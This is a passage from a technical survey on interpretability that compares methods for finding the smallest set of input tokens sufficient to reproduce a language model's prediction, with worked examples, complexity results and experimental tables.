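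Some of GPT-2's problems may not recur in newer models. GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each position, and it never saw a lone "the" at position 50 in training. Llama models encode only the distances between tokens, so a lone "the" produces the same prediction at any position. Large gaps between the remaining tokens are still unusual for them, and none of these studies compares a large decoder's predictions on incomplete contexts with the exact sum. That comparison is feasible when only one token is missing, because the sum then has one term for each token in the vocabulary. For GPT-2, computing it exactly takes about 50,000 evaluations. Anyone who plans to search for sufficient subsets can first run this check on a few dozen contexts to measure how far the model's predictions on incomplete contexts are from the probabilities in the objective.

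## Searching for a short sufficient subset

After choosing a removal rule, testers still have to find the subset. The only sure method is to test every subset in order of size until one is sufficient, which soon becomes too slow. Suppose the context has 40 tokens and every rationale must include the last one. If the smallest sufficient subset has six tokens, an exhaustive search may test about 670,000 subsets, and going on to seven tokens could take 3.3 million more. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Researchers therefore use procedures that test far fewer subsets but sometimes return a larger subset than necessary.

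One option is to search only certain kinds of subset. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) looks for the shortest run of tokens at the end of a context from which a language model still predicts the next token correctly, with a probability at least 0.2 above that of the runner-up. A context of $t$ tokens has only $t$ such runs. Each is ordinary text that starts partway through, so the model is not given input as unnatural as a lone "the" at position 50. If the removal rule is the same, the length of a sufficient run is an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient subset, but the bound can be loose. In the Supreme Court sentence, a run that reaches back to "Supreme" has nine words, while the rationale has four. In the four-token example, the search tests d (.15), cd (.25) and bcd (.78), and stops at three tokens, one more than the minimum.

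### Adding tokens one at a time

Vafa and colleagues build the rationale from the bottom up. To explain a predicted token $y_t$, greedy rationalization goes through these steps:

1. Start with the token just before $y_t$, which a transformer needs.
2. Run the model on the current subset $S$. If its top prediction is $y_t$, stop.
3. Otherwise, run the model once for each remaining token $k$, with $k$ added to $S$, and record the probability $p(y_t \mid y_{S \cup \{k\}})$.
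4. Keep the token that gives the highest probability, and return to step 2.

In one illustration, the model has predicted "bark" and the subset so far contains only "dogs". The probability of "bark" is .41 if "loud" is added, .13 if "hungry" is added and .04 if "The" is added, so the search adds "loud" to the rationale. For translation, the candidates at each step include both source and target tokens. The search always ends because in the worst case it reaches the full context, which is sufficient whenever $y_t$ was the model's top choice.

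The procedure uses only the model's output probabilities, so it needs no gradients or attention weights. An interface that reports only the few most probable tokens may not be enough, since $y_t$ can rank far below these while the subset is still small.

The cost depends mostly on the length of the rationale. A transformer takes on the order of $n^2$ operations to process $n$ tokens, and there are at most $t$ candidates at the step where the subset grows to $n$ tokens. For a rationale of $m$ tokens, the total is therefore at most on the order of

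$$\sum_{n=1}^{m} t\,n^2 = t\,\frac{m(m+1)(2m+1)}{6} = O(m^3 t).$$

One pass over the full context takes $O(t^2)$ time. The search takes $O(m^3 t)$ time, which stays within $O(t^2)$ if $m = O(t^{1/3})$. Ignoring constants, this allows a subset of about 10 tokens for a context of 1,000 and 20 for a context of 8,000.

These growth rates understate the computation the method needs on short texts. The prompts about countries and capitals have roughly 40 tokens, and their greedy rationales average about seven, which is twice the cube root of 40. By the formula, such a search takes about as much computation as three full passes. But on short inputs, most of a transformer's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, not its square. The search processes nearly 1,000 tokens in total, so it takes about as much computation as 24 full passes.

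The greedy search took 0.30 seconds per rationale on these prompts, compared with more than 60 seconds for exhaustive search. Vafa and colleagues ran the exhaustive search only on examples whose smallest rationale had six tokens or fewer, so its average over all examples would be longer.

In the four-token example, greedy rationalization starts from the empty subset and picks token a (.40), because b and c reach only .20 each. It then adds b (.45) and c (.85) and stops at abc, although bc would have been enough. The procedure cannot remove a after adding it. It also saves little work on an input this small, since it tests ten subsets and an exhaustive search would find bc after eleven at most.

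Vafa and colleagues motivate the greedy approach by analogy with set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Greedy search has a guarantee for set cover because a set's contribution never grows as other sets are added. The guarantee doesn't carry over to language models, where a token's contribution can grow. Token c raises the probability by .10 when added to the empty subset and by .60 when added to b.

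Another weakness is easier to repair. Step 4 compares candidates by the probability they give $y_t$, but step 2 checks whether $y_t$ is the top prediction. Suppose one candidate gives $y_t$ a probability of .30 and another token .35, while a second candidate gives $y_t$ .25 and every other token less than .20. Greedy rationalization keeps the first candidate and continues searching, even though the second would have ended the search. Each run of the model produces the whole distribution, so an implementation can check every candidate for sufficiency with almost no extra computation.

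### Removing tokens one at a time

Carter and colleagues search in the opposite direction. Their backward selection needs a score $f$ for the decision, such as the probability of a class, a threshold $\tau$ above which the decision counts as reached, and a mask for missing features. It has two phases:

1. Start with the full input. Mask each remaining token in turn and run the model. Remove the token whose absence leaves $f$ highest, and put it on top of a stack. Repeat until no tokens remain.
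2. Start again from nothing. Return tokens from the top of the stack, so that the last one removed comes back first, and stop when $f$ reaches $\tau$.

The first phase runs as follows on the four-token example.

| Tokens remaining | Value of p after removing each | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| abcd | a .78, b .46, c .47, d .85 | d |
| abc | a .80, b .44, c .45 | a |
| bc | b .20, c .20 | b (tie) |
| c | c .10 | c |

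With $\tau = .5$, the second phase adds back c (.20) and then b (.80), and stops at bc, the smallest sufficient subset. Token a looks useful alone, but not when b and c are both present. This is why Carter and colleagues argue for working backwards. Each choice depends on the model's output for all the remaining tokens together, so it takes their interactions into account.

The removals have to continue after the probability first falls below the threshold, as Carter and colleagues show using an image of a handwritten 9 and a threshold of .7. As they removed pixels, the classifier's probability dropped below .7 and later rose to .704 with far fewer pixels remaining.

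Running the first phase to the end also explains why no single token can be removed from the result. That phase passed through this subset, tried removing each of its tokens, and kept the removal with the highest score. That score was below the threshold, so every other removal scored below it too. This proof only works if the same score is used to choose which token to remove and to decide whether a subset is sufficient. That holds for a classifier with a threshold, but not for next-token prediction, where removing the token that most lowers the probability of $y_t$ might lower its rivals' probabilities even more, leaving $y_t$ as the top prediction. An implementation for sequence models would again have to check the top prediction after each candidate removal.

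The main drawback of backward selection is that it takes $t + (t-1) + \dots + 1 = t(t+1)/2$ runs of the model. For 40 tokens that is 820 runs, compared with about 220 for a seven-token greedy rationale. For 1,000 tokens it is about 500,000, compared with about 6,000, and most of the 500,000 are on inputs of several hundred tokens. Counted as in the earlier derivation, the total is $O(t^4)$ operations. Carter and colleagues point out that a GPU can process all the candidates of one step in parallel, but the $t$ steps must still run in sequence.

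A variant that needs less computation masks each token once, ranks the tokens by how much the output changes, and never updates the ranking. When Carter and colleagues used such a ranking on beer reviews and added words until they reached the threshold, the rationales were significantly longer than those from backward selection. Rescoring the tokens after every removal therefore seems to be worth the extra computation.

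*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) applies the same idea to the written reasoning of language models. Its "greedy pruning" starts from a complete chain of reasoning and repeatedly deletes the token whose removal least reduces the likelihood of either the answer alone or the reasoning and answer together. This procedure is meant to rank the tokens, and the paper does not claim that the intermediate subsets are optimal.

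Vafa and colleagues object that subtractive methods are inefficient and do not aim to form sufficient explanations. The first objection is fair for long contexts. The second applies to methods that delete words until the prediction changes, but not to backward selection, which tests for sufficiency directly.

### When each direction fails

Greedy rationalization is likely to fail when tokens matter only in combination, like b and c. It picks the token that helps most by itself, so it may collect several tokens before it reaches the combination that makes them unnecessary.

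Backward selection can initially miss a small sufficient subset when a larger one supports the prediction more strongly. Suppose a model predicts "Tokyo". An earlier mention of "Tokyo" gives this prediction a probability of .70, while "capital", "of" and "Japan" together give it .95 but do little separately. Assume that any subset gives the same probability as the strongest clue it contains. Greedy rationalization picks the earlier "Tokyo" and stops with one token. Backward selection removes that token first, because the probability stays at .95 without it, and keeps the other three. Carter and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the strongest group first for functions of this form. Their full algorithm then searches the remaining tokens for further subsets, so it would find "Tokyo" in the second round, but its first result alone is three times as long as necessary.

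The removal rule also affects the two directions differently. Greedy rationalization makes its first choices on nearly empty contexts, where an ordinary sequence model behaves worst, and never revises them. Backward selection starts with nearly complete contexts, so its early removals are more reliable. But its last few removals, which determine which tokens remain, still involve small subsets.

A deletion pass after greedy rationalization corrects some of its mistakes. The tester removes each token of the rationale in turn and leaves it out if the rest is still sufficient. For abc, removing b gives .44 and removing c gives .45, so both stay, but removing a gives .80, so the pass drops a and reaches bc. One sweep over $m$ tokens takes $m$ runs on very short inputs, which is much less computation than the greedy search. Dropping one token can make another unnecessary, so the tester should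 repeat the sweep until it removes nothing. At that point, no single token can be removed without losing sufficiency, even under the top-prediction rule.

The deletion pass can only choose among tokens the greedy search has collected. If greedy rationalization reaches sufficiency with a, e and f and never adds b or c, deletion cannot produce bc. For short contexts, it makes sense to run both directions and keep the shorter result. For contexts of thousands of tokens, greedy rationalization with a deletion pass is probably the most thorough search that is practical.

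### Swapping tokens at a fixed size

Hase and colleagues avoid committing to a direction. Their parallel local search fixes the number of tokens $k$ in advance and looks for the subset of that size with the best score, such as the highest probability for the model's original prediction:

1. Draw ten random subsets of $k$ tokens and score each one.
2. For each of the ten, propose a change by swapping one kept token for one hidden token. If any of the runs has already tried the resulting subset, keep swapping until a new one turns up.
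3. Score the new subset, and move to it only if it is better than the current one.
4. Stop after 100 evaluations per run, or 1,000 in all, and return the best subset found.

A swap can undo an early mistake. In the four-token example with $k = 2$, a run that starts at ad (.42) can move to ab (.45) by replacing d with b, and then to bc (.80) by replacing a with c. Greedy rationalization also reaches ab, but it cannot then replace a with c.

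Hase and colleagues compared this search with random search, which scores 1,000 random subsets, and with the attribution method LIME, giving all three the same budget. The table gives sufficiency scores for BERT classifiers they trained on reduced inputs. The score is the drop in the predicted class's probability, in percentage points, when the model receives only the selected tokens, so lower is better. The scores are averages over subsets that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens.

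| Dataset | Average document length | LIME | Random search | Parallel local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| BoolQ | 120 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| FEVER | 279 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −3.7 |
| MultiRC | 315 | −5.9 | −6.0 | −9.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | −14.9 | −12.7 | −20.3 |

The advantage over random search tends to grow with document length, from about one point on SNLI to more than seven on Evidence Inference, plausibly because random sampling covers a smaller share of the possible subsets in longer documents. More surprisingly, random search beats LIME on four of the five datasets. Choosing a subset from a ranking of individual tokens, even a careful one, can give worse results than sampling a thousand subsets at random and keeping the best.

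On short film reviews, parallel local search matched the sufficiency scores of exhaustive search. These reviews are an easy test, because a ten-token review has at most 252 subsets of any one size. A budget of 1,000 evaluations is enough to try them all, and even random search came within 0.02 points of the optimum. The search is also slow on the longest documents, where 500 explanations at one size took about five hours on one GPU, or 36 seconds each.

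The method does not minimise subset size, but testers can adapt it by trying $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ until they find a sufficient subset. Each size needs its own budget of evaluations, and a failed search does not rule out a sufficient subset of that size, because the search may have missed it. A 40-token context has 3.3 million subsets of size seven that include the last token, and 1,000 evaluations cover 0.03 per cent of them. Starting from a greedy rationale with one token removed would probably work better than starting at random. Hase and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results do not show how well swapping works when the output is one of 50,000 tokens.

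### Training a model to output its own subset

All these procedures run the model many times for each explanation. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues move the work into training. Their method, sufficient subset training, gives a classifier two outputs: the usual prediction $h_1(x)$, and a vector $h_2(x)$ with a number between 0 and 1 for every input token. The explanation $S$ consists of the tokens whose number is at least .5. During training, each example passes through the network twice, first complete and then with the tokens outside $S$ replaced. The total loss is

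$$L = L_{pred} + \lambda L_{faith} + \xi L_{card}.$$

The prediction loss $L_{pred}$ is the cross-entropy between $h_1(x)$ and the correct label, as in ordinary training. The faithfulness loss $L_{faith}$ is the cross-entropy between the prediction on the reduced input and the class predicted on the full input, so it penalises insufficient subsets. The cardinality loss $L_{card}$ is the sum of the numbers in $h_2(x)$, so minimising it favours small subsets. Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and tuned $\xi$.

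The experiments used BERT models trained on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, with removed tokens replaced by either BERT's mask token or random tokens. The baselines were backward selection and Anchors, both applied to ordinary BERT classifiers. Anchors samples variations of a text and looks for words that nearly always preserve the prediction. In the table, Size is the average share of the input in the subset, and the last two columns give the share of test examples for which the subset was sufficient under each type of replacement.

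| Dataset and method | Seconds per explanation | Size | Sufficient with masks | Sufficient with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Anchors | 22.4 | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| IMDB, backward selection | 14.9 | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| IMDB, trained with masks | about 0.001 | 29.0% | 98.1% | 75.7% |
| IMDB, trained with random tokens | about 0.001 | 49.7% | 77.7% | 95.7% |
| SNLI, Anchors | 94.8 | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
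| SNLI, backward selection | 23.1 | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| SNLI, trained with masks | about 0.001 | 39.0% | 95.9% | 44.8% |
| SNLI, trained with random tokens | about 0.001 | 53.7% | 93.1% | 95.4% |

The trained model is much faster than backward selection, but its subsets are not short. On IMDB, with removed tokens masked, backward selection's subsets were sufficient almost exactly as often as the trained model's, and they were shorter. On SNLI, the trained model's subsets were sufficient about twice as often but were three times as long. Backward selection's low rate on SNLI is odd, because the algorithm guarantees that its subsets reach the threshold under the mask used in the search. The evaluation may have used a different mask or threshold.

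The sizes of the subsets trained with random tokens, 49.7 and 53.7 per cent, also need cautious interpretation. Bassan and colleagues attribute them to random replacements being a harder test than masks. But in an experiment on handwritten digits, they found that subsets settle at 50 per cent of the input when $\xi$ is close to zero, because the numbers in $h_2(x)$ then barely move from their random starting values. The text models may partly have the same problem, a cardinality loss too weak to shorten the subsets. A larger $\xi$ would give shorter subsets that are sufficient less often, and no single value suits every example, as with the penalty $\lambda$ in the older classifier methods.

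Training with masks took 9,713 seconds on IMDB, compared with 4,974 for an ordinary classifier, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Backward selection takes 15 seconds per explanation, so training with masks saves time only after about 320 explanations, not counting the additional runs needed to tune $\xi$. The method suits a company that has to explain every decision its classifier makes. It is less suitable for someone who wants the smallest sufficient subset for a few hundred predictions of an existing model, because it explains a newly trained model and does not search further on individual examples.

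Sequence models add a further obstacle, because testing a separate subset for every prediction during training brings back the $O(T^3)$ cost of trained selectors.

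## Measuring the distance to the smallest subset

A search method can beat all its rivals and still return far more tokens than necessary. When Vafa and colleagues explained German–English translations, the greedy rationales averaged 4.9 source tokens, compared with 10.2 for the best of five attribution methods. They did not look for the smallest rationales, so 4.9 may be close to the smallest possible average or twice as large. To judge how well a method meets the objective, testers need to know the size of the smallest sufficient subset. They can then divide the size of the method's rationale by the size of the smallest one to get the approximation ratio, which is 1 when the method's rationale is as small as possible.

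### Exhaustive search

An exhaustive search tests subsets from smallest to largest, so the first sufficient subset it finds is a smallest one. In a 40-token context whose last token must be kept, choosing a subset of $k$ tokens means choosing $k-1$ of the other 39. The times in the table assume a computer that tests 10,000 subsets per second.

| Size | Subsets of this size | Subsets up to this size | Time to test them all |
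|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82,251 | 92,171 | 9 seconds |
| 6 | 575,757 | 667,928 | 67 seconds |
| 7 | 3,262,623 | 3,930,551 | 6.6 minutes |
| 8 | 15,380,937 | 19,311,488 | 32 minutes |
| 10 | 211,915,132 | 292,750,368 | 8.1 hours |
| 40 | 1 | 549,755,813,888 | 1.7 years |

Confirming that a given seven-token subset is sufficient takes one run of the model, but proving that no smaller subset is sufficient takes 667,928 runs, one for every subset of up to six tokens. In a 100-token context, the proof takes about 75 million runs.

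### Approximation ratios on GPT-2

Vafa and colleagues calculated approximation ratios on their prompts that lead GPT-2 from a word such as "Japan" to a related word such as "Tokyo". They drew 50 prompts at random from the 175 that GPT-2 completed correctly, ran an exhaustive search on them, and kept the 40 whose smallest rationale had at most six tokens. The table gives average lengths over the 175 prompts and average ratios over the 40. The six attribution methods add tokens in order of score.

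| Method | Mean length | Mean approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| Attention, averaged over all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 |
| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 4.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient times embedding | 38.0 | 7.4 |

The lengths alone show that greedy rationales are about half as long as those of the best rival. The ratios also show that they could not have been much shorter, since they were only about 20 per cent longer than the optimum. If the optimum is five tokens, a method that returned a whole 40-token prompt would have a ratio of 8, so a ratio of 7.4 is close to the worst possible.

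The average of 1.2 doesn't determine how often greedy rationalization found the optimum. It could come from one extra token on every five-token optimum, or from 36 optimal rationales and four that were three times the optimal length. The difference matters to someone who relies on individual explanations, so testers should report the share of optimal rationales as well as the average.

A bigger limitation is that the ratios cover only 40 prompts, leaving out the ten whose optimum is at least seven tokens. The omission could favour greedy rationalization in two ways. First, a longer rationale takes more steps to build, which gives the search more chances to add a token that later becomes unnecessary. Second, the rivals' ratios cannot get as high when the optimum is long. If the optimum is ten tokens, even returning the whole prompt gives a ratio of only 4. The table may therefore overstate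 the lead of greedy rationalization on harder predictions.

The mean lengths allow a rough estimate of how close greedy rationales came to the smallest ones on the unsolved prompts. Dividing each competing method's mean length by its ratio suggests that the smallest rationales for the 40 solved prompts had between five and six tokens on average, so the greedy ones had between six and seven. For the overall greedy average to be 7.1, greedy rationales for the unsolved fifth of prompts must have averaged roughly 8 to 11 tokens. The smallest rationales for those prompts have at least 7 tokens, so the ratio was probably no worse than about 1.5.

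This is reassuring for short template prompts with one obvious clue, but it is little evidence about ordinary text. On narrative passages, the greedy rationales of Vafa and colleagues averaged 17.9 tokens. Ruling out every subset of up to 16 tokens in a 75-token passage would take more than $2 \times 10^{15}$ model runs, or over 7,000 years at 10,000 runs per second.

### Why no fast method has a guarantee

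No known proof guarantees that greedy rationalization always stays within twice the optimum, which would let us trust it without an exhaustive search. Existing proofs instead suggest that the optimum is hard to find. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding a smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete for classifiers with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, when a fixed baseline stands in for the missing features. Checking a proposed subset is easy, but a fast method for finding a smallest one in every network would also give fast solutions to every other problem in the class NP, including many that have resisted them for decades.

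The problem becomes harder when the prediction has to hold for any values of the missing features. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that the problem is then $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for networks with binary inputs, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur extended this to continuous inputs. Even checking one subset is hard, because it requires showing that no values of the missing features would change the prediction. As far as anyone knows, the search would still be slow in the worst case even if each check were instant.

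In the table, $n$ is the number of input features and $\varepsilon$ is any positive number. The last column gives a ratio that is provably hard to guarantee.

| Missing features take | Checking one subset | Finding a smallest subset | Ratio that is hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed baseline values | one run of the model | NP-complete | $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ |
| values from a distribution | many runs, for an estimate | NP$^{PP}$-hard | $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ |
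| any values | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ |

For a fixed baseline, no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better ratio than returning the full input, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. This is because the full input is at most $n$ times as large as the smallest subset, if that subset has at least one feature, and $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ can be almost as large as $n$.

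The difficulty also arises with decision trees, which people often regard as easy to interpret. In *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, Kozachinskiy (2023) proved that no fast algorithm can always tell two kinds of tree apart, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. In the first kind, a tiny subset of features fixes the class for almost all fillings. In the second, any subset that fixes the class for even a small fraction of fillings must include almost every feature.

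Linear models are an exception. Barceló and colleagues showed that the problem is easy for a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Each missing input can lower the total by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. The smallest sufficient subset therefore consists of the inputs that could lower the total the most, and sorting the inputs by this amount finds it. If language models behaved like this, an attribution method that ranks tokens individually would find this subset too.

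### Where the set-cover guarantee breaks down

Greedy search does have a guarantee for set cover, the problem that inspired greedy rationalization. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026) describe the two properties behind such guarantees in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*. A function of subsets is monotone if adding an element never lowers its value. It is submodular if the gain from adding an element never grows as the subset grows. The number of items a collection of sets covers has both properties, so a greedy cover is larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows at most logarithmically with the size of the problem.

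Bassan, Huang and Katz measure the value of a subset as the probability that the class stays the same when the missing features take random values. They show that for a single prediction, this value is neither monotone nor submodular. It is not supermodular either, which would mean that a feature's gain never shrinks as the subset grows. The four-token example from earlier has all three failures. The value drops from bc to bcd, so it is not monotone, and token c adds more after b is included, so it is not submodular. Token a adds .30 to the empty subset but only .05 to bc, so the value is not supermodular.

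Monotone functions that are nearly submodular have a weaker guarantee. It depends on the submodularity ratio, which compares the gains from adding elements separately with the gain from adding them together. The ratio is 1 for a submodular function and lower for others. In the example, after greedy rationalization has picked a, b and c add .05 and .04 separately but .45 together, which gives a ratio of .20. The guarantee doesn't apply to the example in any case, because the dip at bcd means the function isn't monotone. For a real prompt, calculating the ratio would require the value of every subset, which is more work than the exhaustive search it is meant to replace.

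Monotonicity does hold when the goal is a global explanation, meaning one set of features for all inputs. Suppose a model's two classes are equally likely given the features revealed so far. Two random inputs that share these features then have the same class with probability .5. Suppose one more feature changes the odds to 9 to 1, in favour of one class for half the inputs and the other class for the rest. Two inputs that also share this feature have the same class with probability $.9^2 + .1^2 = .82$. Averaged over inputs, this probability can never fall when a feature is added, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. But for an input in the less likely class, the probability that another input sharing its features has the same class drops from .5 to .1, so monotonicity can fail for a single prediction.

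Bassan, Huang and Katz use this difference to prove guarantees for greedy searches for global explanations, assuming that features are independent. They also prove that no comparable guarantee is possible for single predictions unless P = NP, even with a dataset of one example. The global results help little with text, because the fifth word of one document is unrelated to the fifth word of another.

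Exhaustive search is also slower without monotonicity. If adding tokens could never make a sufficient subset insufficient, one failed test of a 30-token subset would rule out all of its subsets. Any token whose removal from the full context changed the prediction would also have to be in every rationale. Neither shortcut is valid for a language model, so the search must test each small subset separately.

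### What the proofs imply for trained models

These worst-case results show that every fast algorithm fails on some networks and inputs. The proofs construct such networks by building logic puzzles and similar problems into them. A language model trained on ordinary text may rarely or never behave like these networks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that their limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods in practice.

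The complexity results also describe how the work grows as inputs get longer. A 20-token context whose last token is fixed has only 524,288 candidate subsets, so an exhaustive search is feasible whatever the problem's complexity class. If the smallest sufficient subset never exceeds six tokens, including the fixed one, the work grows with the fifth power of the context length, which is steep but not exponential.

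The greedy ratio of 1.2 is therefore compatible with the theory, but the theory rules out treating it as a general property of the algorithm. Nobody can prove that a method will stay near the optimum on every new model and type of text, so testers have to measure the ratio again when either changes.

### Failed deletions do not prove minimality

Without monotonicity, a rationale may not be subset-minimal even if deleting any one of its tokens changes the prediction. Consider a model with two outputs and a rationale of three tokens, x, y and z, where $p$ is the probability of the original output.

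| Subset | xyz | xy | xz | yz | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of p | **.65** | .40 | .45 | .30 | **.60** |

Deleting any one token from xyz brings the probability below .5, so a search that stops when every single deletion fails returns all three tokens. Yet x alone is sufficient, so the rationale is three times as long as necessary. This can happen when y and z each count against the prediction but largely cancel each other out when both are present, as "hardly" and "flawed" might in a positive review. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that repeatedly making the least harmful deletion until none is possible does not always produce a subset-minimal explanation of a single prediction.

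Backward selection would do better here. It would remove y first, because xz has the highest probability of the three pairs, and then reach x, provided that z alone scores lower than x alone. If both xy and xz had scored lower than yz, it would have removed x first and never reached x alone.

A complete check of subset-minimality is practical for short rationales. A seven-token rationale whose last token is fixed has 63 proper subsets that contain this token, so testing them all takes 63 runs, compared with six for single deletions. At 20 tokens it takes 524,287 runs, which is under a minute at 10,000 per second. The check covers only subsets of the rationale, so it will miss the smallest sufficient subset if that subset includes a token outside the rationale.

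### Solver-certified explanations

Another line of research uses neural network verifiers, which prove statements about every input in a region. These methods use the robust reading of sufficiency, in which the prediction must stay the same for all nearby values of the missing features. Monotonicity holds under this reading, so a deletion search with an exact verifier does produce a subset-minimal explanation. The explanation can still depend heavily on the deletion order.

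Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, measured how much larger such explanations are than the smallest possible ones. The networks they studied process each feature separately and add up the results. As with a perceptron, ranking the features by how much damage each could do gives a provably smallest explanation. They compared this explanation with the results of two deletion searches on tabular data, one that went through the features in a fixed order and one that started with those the output was least sensitive to.

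| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 16.58 | 16.27 |
| CREDIT | 3.76 | 12.42 | 3.82 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 | 15.60 | 9.45 |

On CREDIT, deletion by sensitivity came within 2 per cent of the optimum on average. On Breast Cancer, it returned about four times as many features as necessary. The effect of deletion order can range from negligible to very large depending on the dataset, and measuring it requires knowing the optimum.

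The same experiments show the risk of replacing proof with sampling. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues checked each feature at 1,000 evenly spaced values instead of using the verifier, the explanations became shorter, but only 31 per cent of them on CREDIT and 25 per cent on FICO HELOC were sufficient.

Additive networks cannot represent interactions between features, which are the main difficulty with text. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow each part of the network to process a small group of features. They prove that finding a smallest explanation is then $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for general networks, even if group size has a fixed limit. The problem becomes tractable again if the groups overlap little, or under a stricter definition of sufficiency.

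Under the stricter definition, a missing feature can take a different value in each part of the network. Suppose two parts share such a feature. One value makes them contribute −2 and 3, and the other makes them contribute 3 and −2. If both parts use the same value, the total is always 1, so the prediction doesn't change. The stricter definition also allows both parts to contribute −2, for a total of −4, and the explanation has to include more features to prevent this. The resulting subset is always sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may not be the smallest such subset.

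Refaeli and colleagues also handle uncertainty by having their verifier compute a lower and an upper bound on the damage each part could do, then running the search once with each. The optimistic run gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest explanation, and the pessimistic run gives an explanation that is guaranteed to be sufficient. If the two sizes match, the answer is exact under the stricter definition.

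Methods for networks without a convenient structure still usually aim for subset-minimal explanations. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses fast approximate bounds to discard many pixels of an image at once, then refines the result with an exact solver. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, its explanations averaged 114 pixels, compared with 160 for an earlier method, VERIX+. Although both methods aim for subset-minimal explanations, those from VERIX+ were therefore on average at least 1.4 times the smallest size. But on a network for traffic signs, VERIX+ had the shorter explanations, with 313 features compared with 333 for FAME.

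Before running the exact solver, Boumazouza and colleagues use attacks on the network to show that certain pixels must stay in the explanation. The number of pixels still in doubt is the worst-case distance to a subset-minimal explanation. For a fully connected digit network, this was 44 pixels out of 225. The exact solver then removed fewer than one pixel on average, so the bound was very loose.

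The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with language models. The fully connected digit network has about 8,000 parameters. The largest network that Boumazouza and colleagues tested, an image classifier called ResNet-2B, has a little over 100,000, and GPT-2 Large has several thousand times as many as that. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B. The method that Boumazouza and colleagues developed finished, but its final explanations kept about three quarters of the pixels.

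Solvers can handle larger models if the claim is narrow enough. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a solver-checked circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The check covers a declared list of 1,280 prompts. The researchers first removed the model's normalization steps and replaced some attention heads with programs. The result certifies connections inside the model and does not identify a smallest subset of input tokens.

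For the objective of Vafa and colleagues, a verifier would instead have to prove that no smaller subset is sufficient, because one run of the model already shows whether a given subset is sufficient under a fixed removal rule such as deletion. None of these tools provides that proof for a language model.

### Reporting results when the optimum is unknown

An unfinished exhaustive search still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient subset. If it has tested every subset of up to six tokens and found none sufficient, the smallest has at least seven. Any sufficient subset gives an upper bound, so testers should run several methods and keep the shortest result. These two bounds limit the approximation ratio, as in three invented examples.

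| Exhaustive search | Shortest subset found by any method | Rationale under test | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| finished, optimum 5 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| no success up to size 6 | 9 | 12 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| no success up to size 4 | 15 | 15 | 1 to 3 |

In the third example, the method under test found the shortest known subset. It would look perfect in a comparison with other methods, but its rationale may be three times as long as the optimum. Dividing the rationale's length by that of the shortest known subset gives only the lower end of the range for the approximation ratio, so testers should not present the result as the ratio itself.

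The lower bound requires a complete search at each size. Suppose a tester samples 10,000 of the 3.3 million seven-token subsets of a 40-token context and finds none that is sufficient. The tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of the subsets are sufficient, but that could still be nearly 1,000 subsets.

Testers should also report the share of predictions for which the search finished, because an average over the successes alone describes only those predictions. For Vafa and colleagues, the search finished on 40 out of 50. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports convergence in a related search for small sets of internal model components that are enough to reproduce a prediction. In models with 124 million to seven billion parameters, the sets had between two and 21 components. That search has a fixed number of repair rounds, and on some predictions it uses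 them all before the set becomes sufficient.

Choosing examples by the length of the context would avoid much of this problem. Vafa and colleagues kept prompts whose smallest rationale was short, so their selection depended on the quantity they were measuring. A tester who uses only contexts of up to 20 tokens needs at most 524,288 runs for each prediction and can find the smallest rationale for every one, even when it has 15 tokens.

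## Choosing baselines and comparing them fairly

When an exhaustive search is infeasible, testers judge an extraction method mainly by comparing it with baselines, and weak baselines make any new method look good. On GPT-2, greedy rationales were about half as long as those from the best of six attribution methods. How much this result supports greedy rationalization depends on how strong those six methods are and whether the comparison was fair.

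### Gradient scores

Let $e_i$ be the input embedding of token $i$, $\tilde e_i$ a reference vector that represents missing information, and $F$ the output to explain, such as the log-probability of the predicted token. Three common baselines use the gradient of $F$, which measures how $F$ responds to tiny changes in $e_i$.

| Method | Score of token i |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert \nabla_{e_i} F(e) \rVert_2$ |
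| Gradient times embedding | $e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} F(e)$ |
| Integrated gradients | $(e_i - \tilde e_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} F(\tilde e + \alpha(e - \tilde e))\, d\alpha$ |

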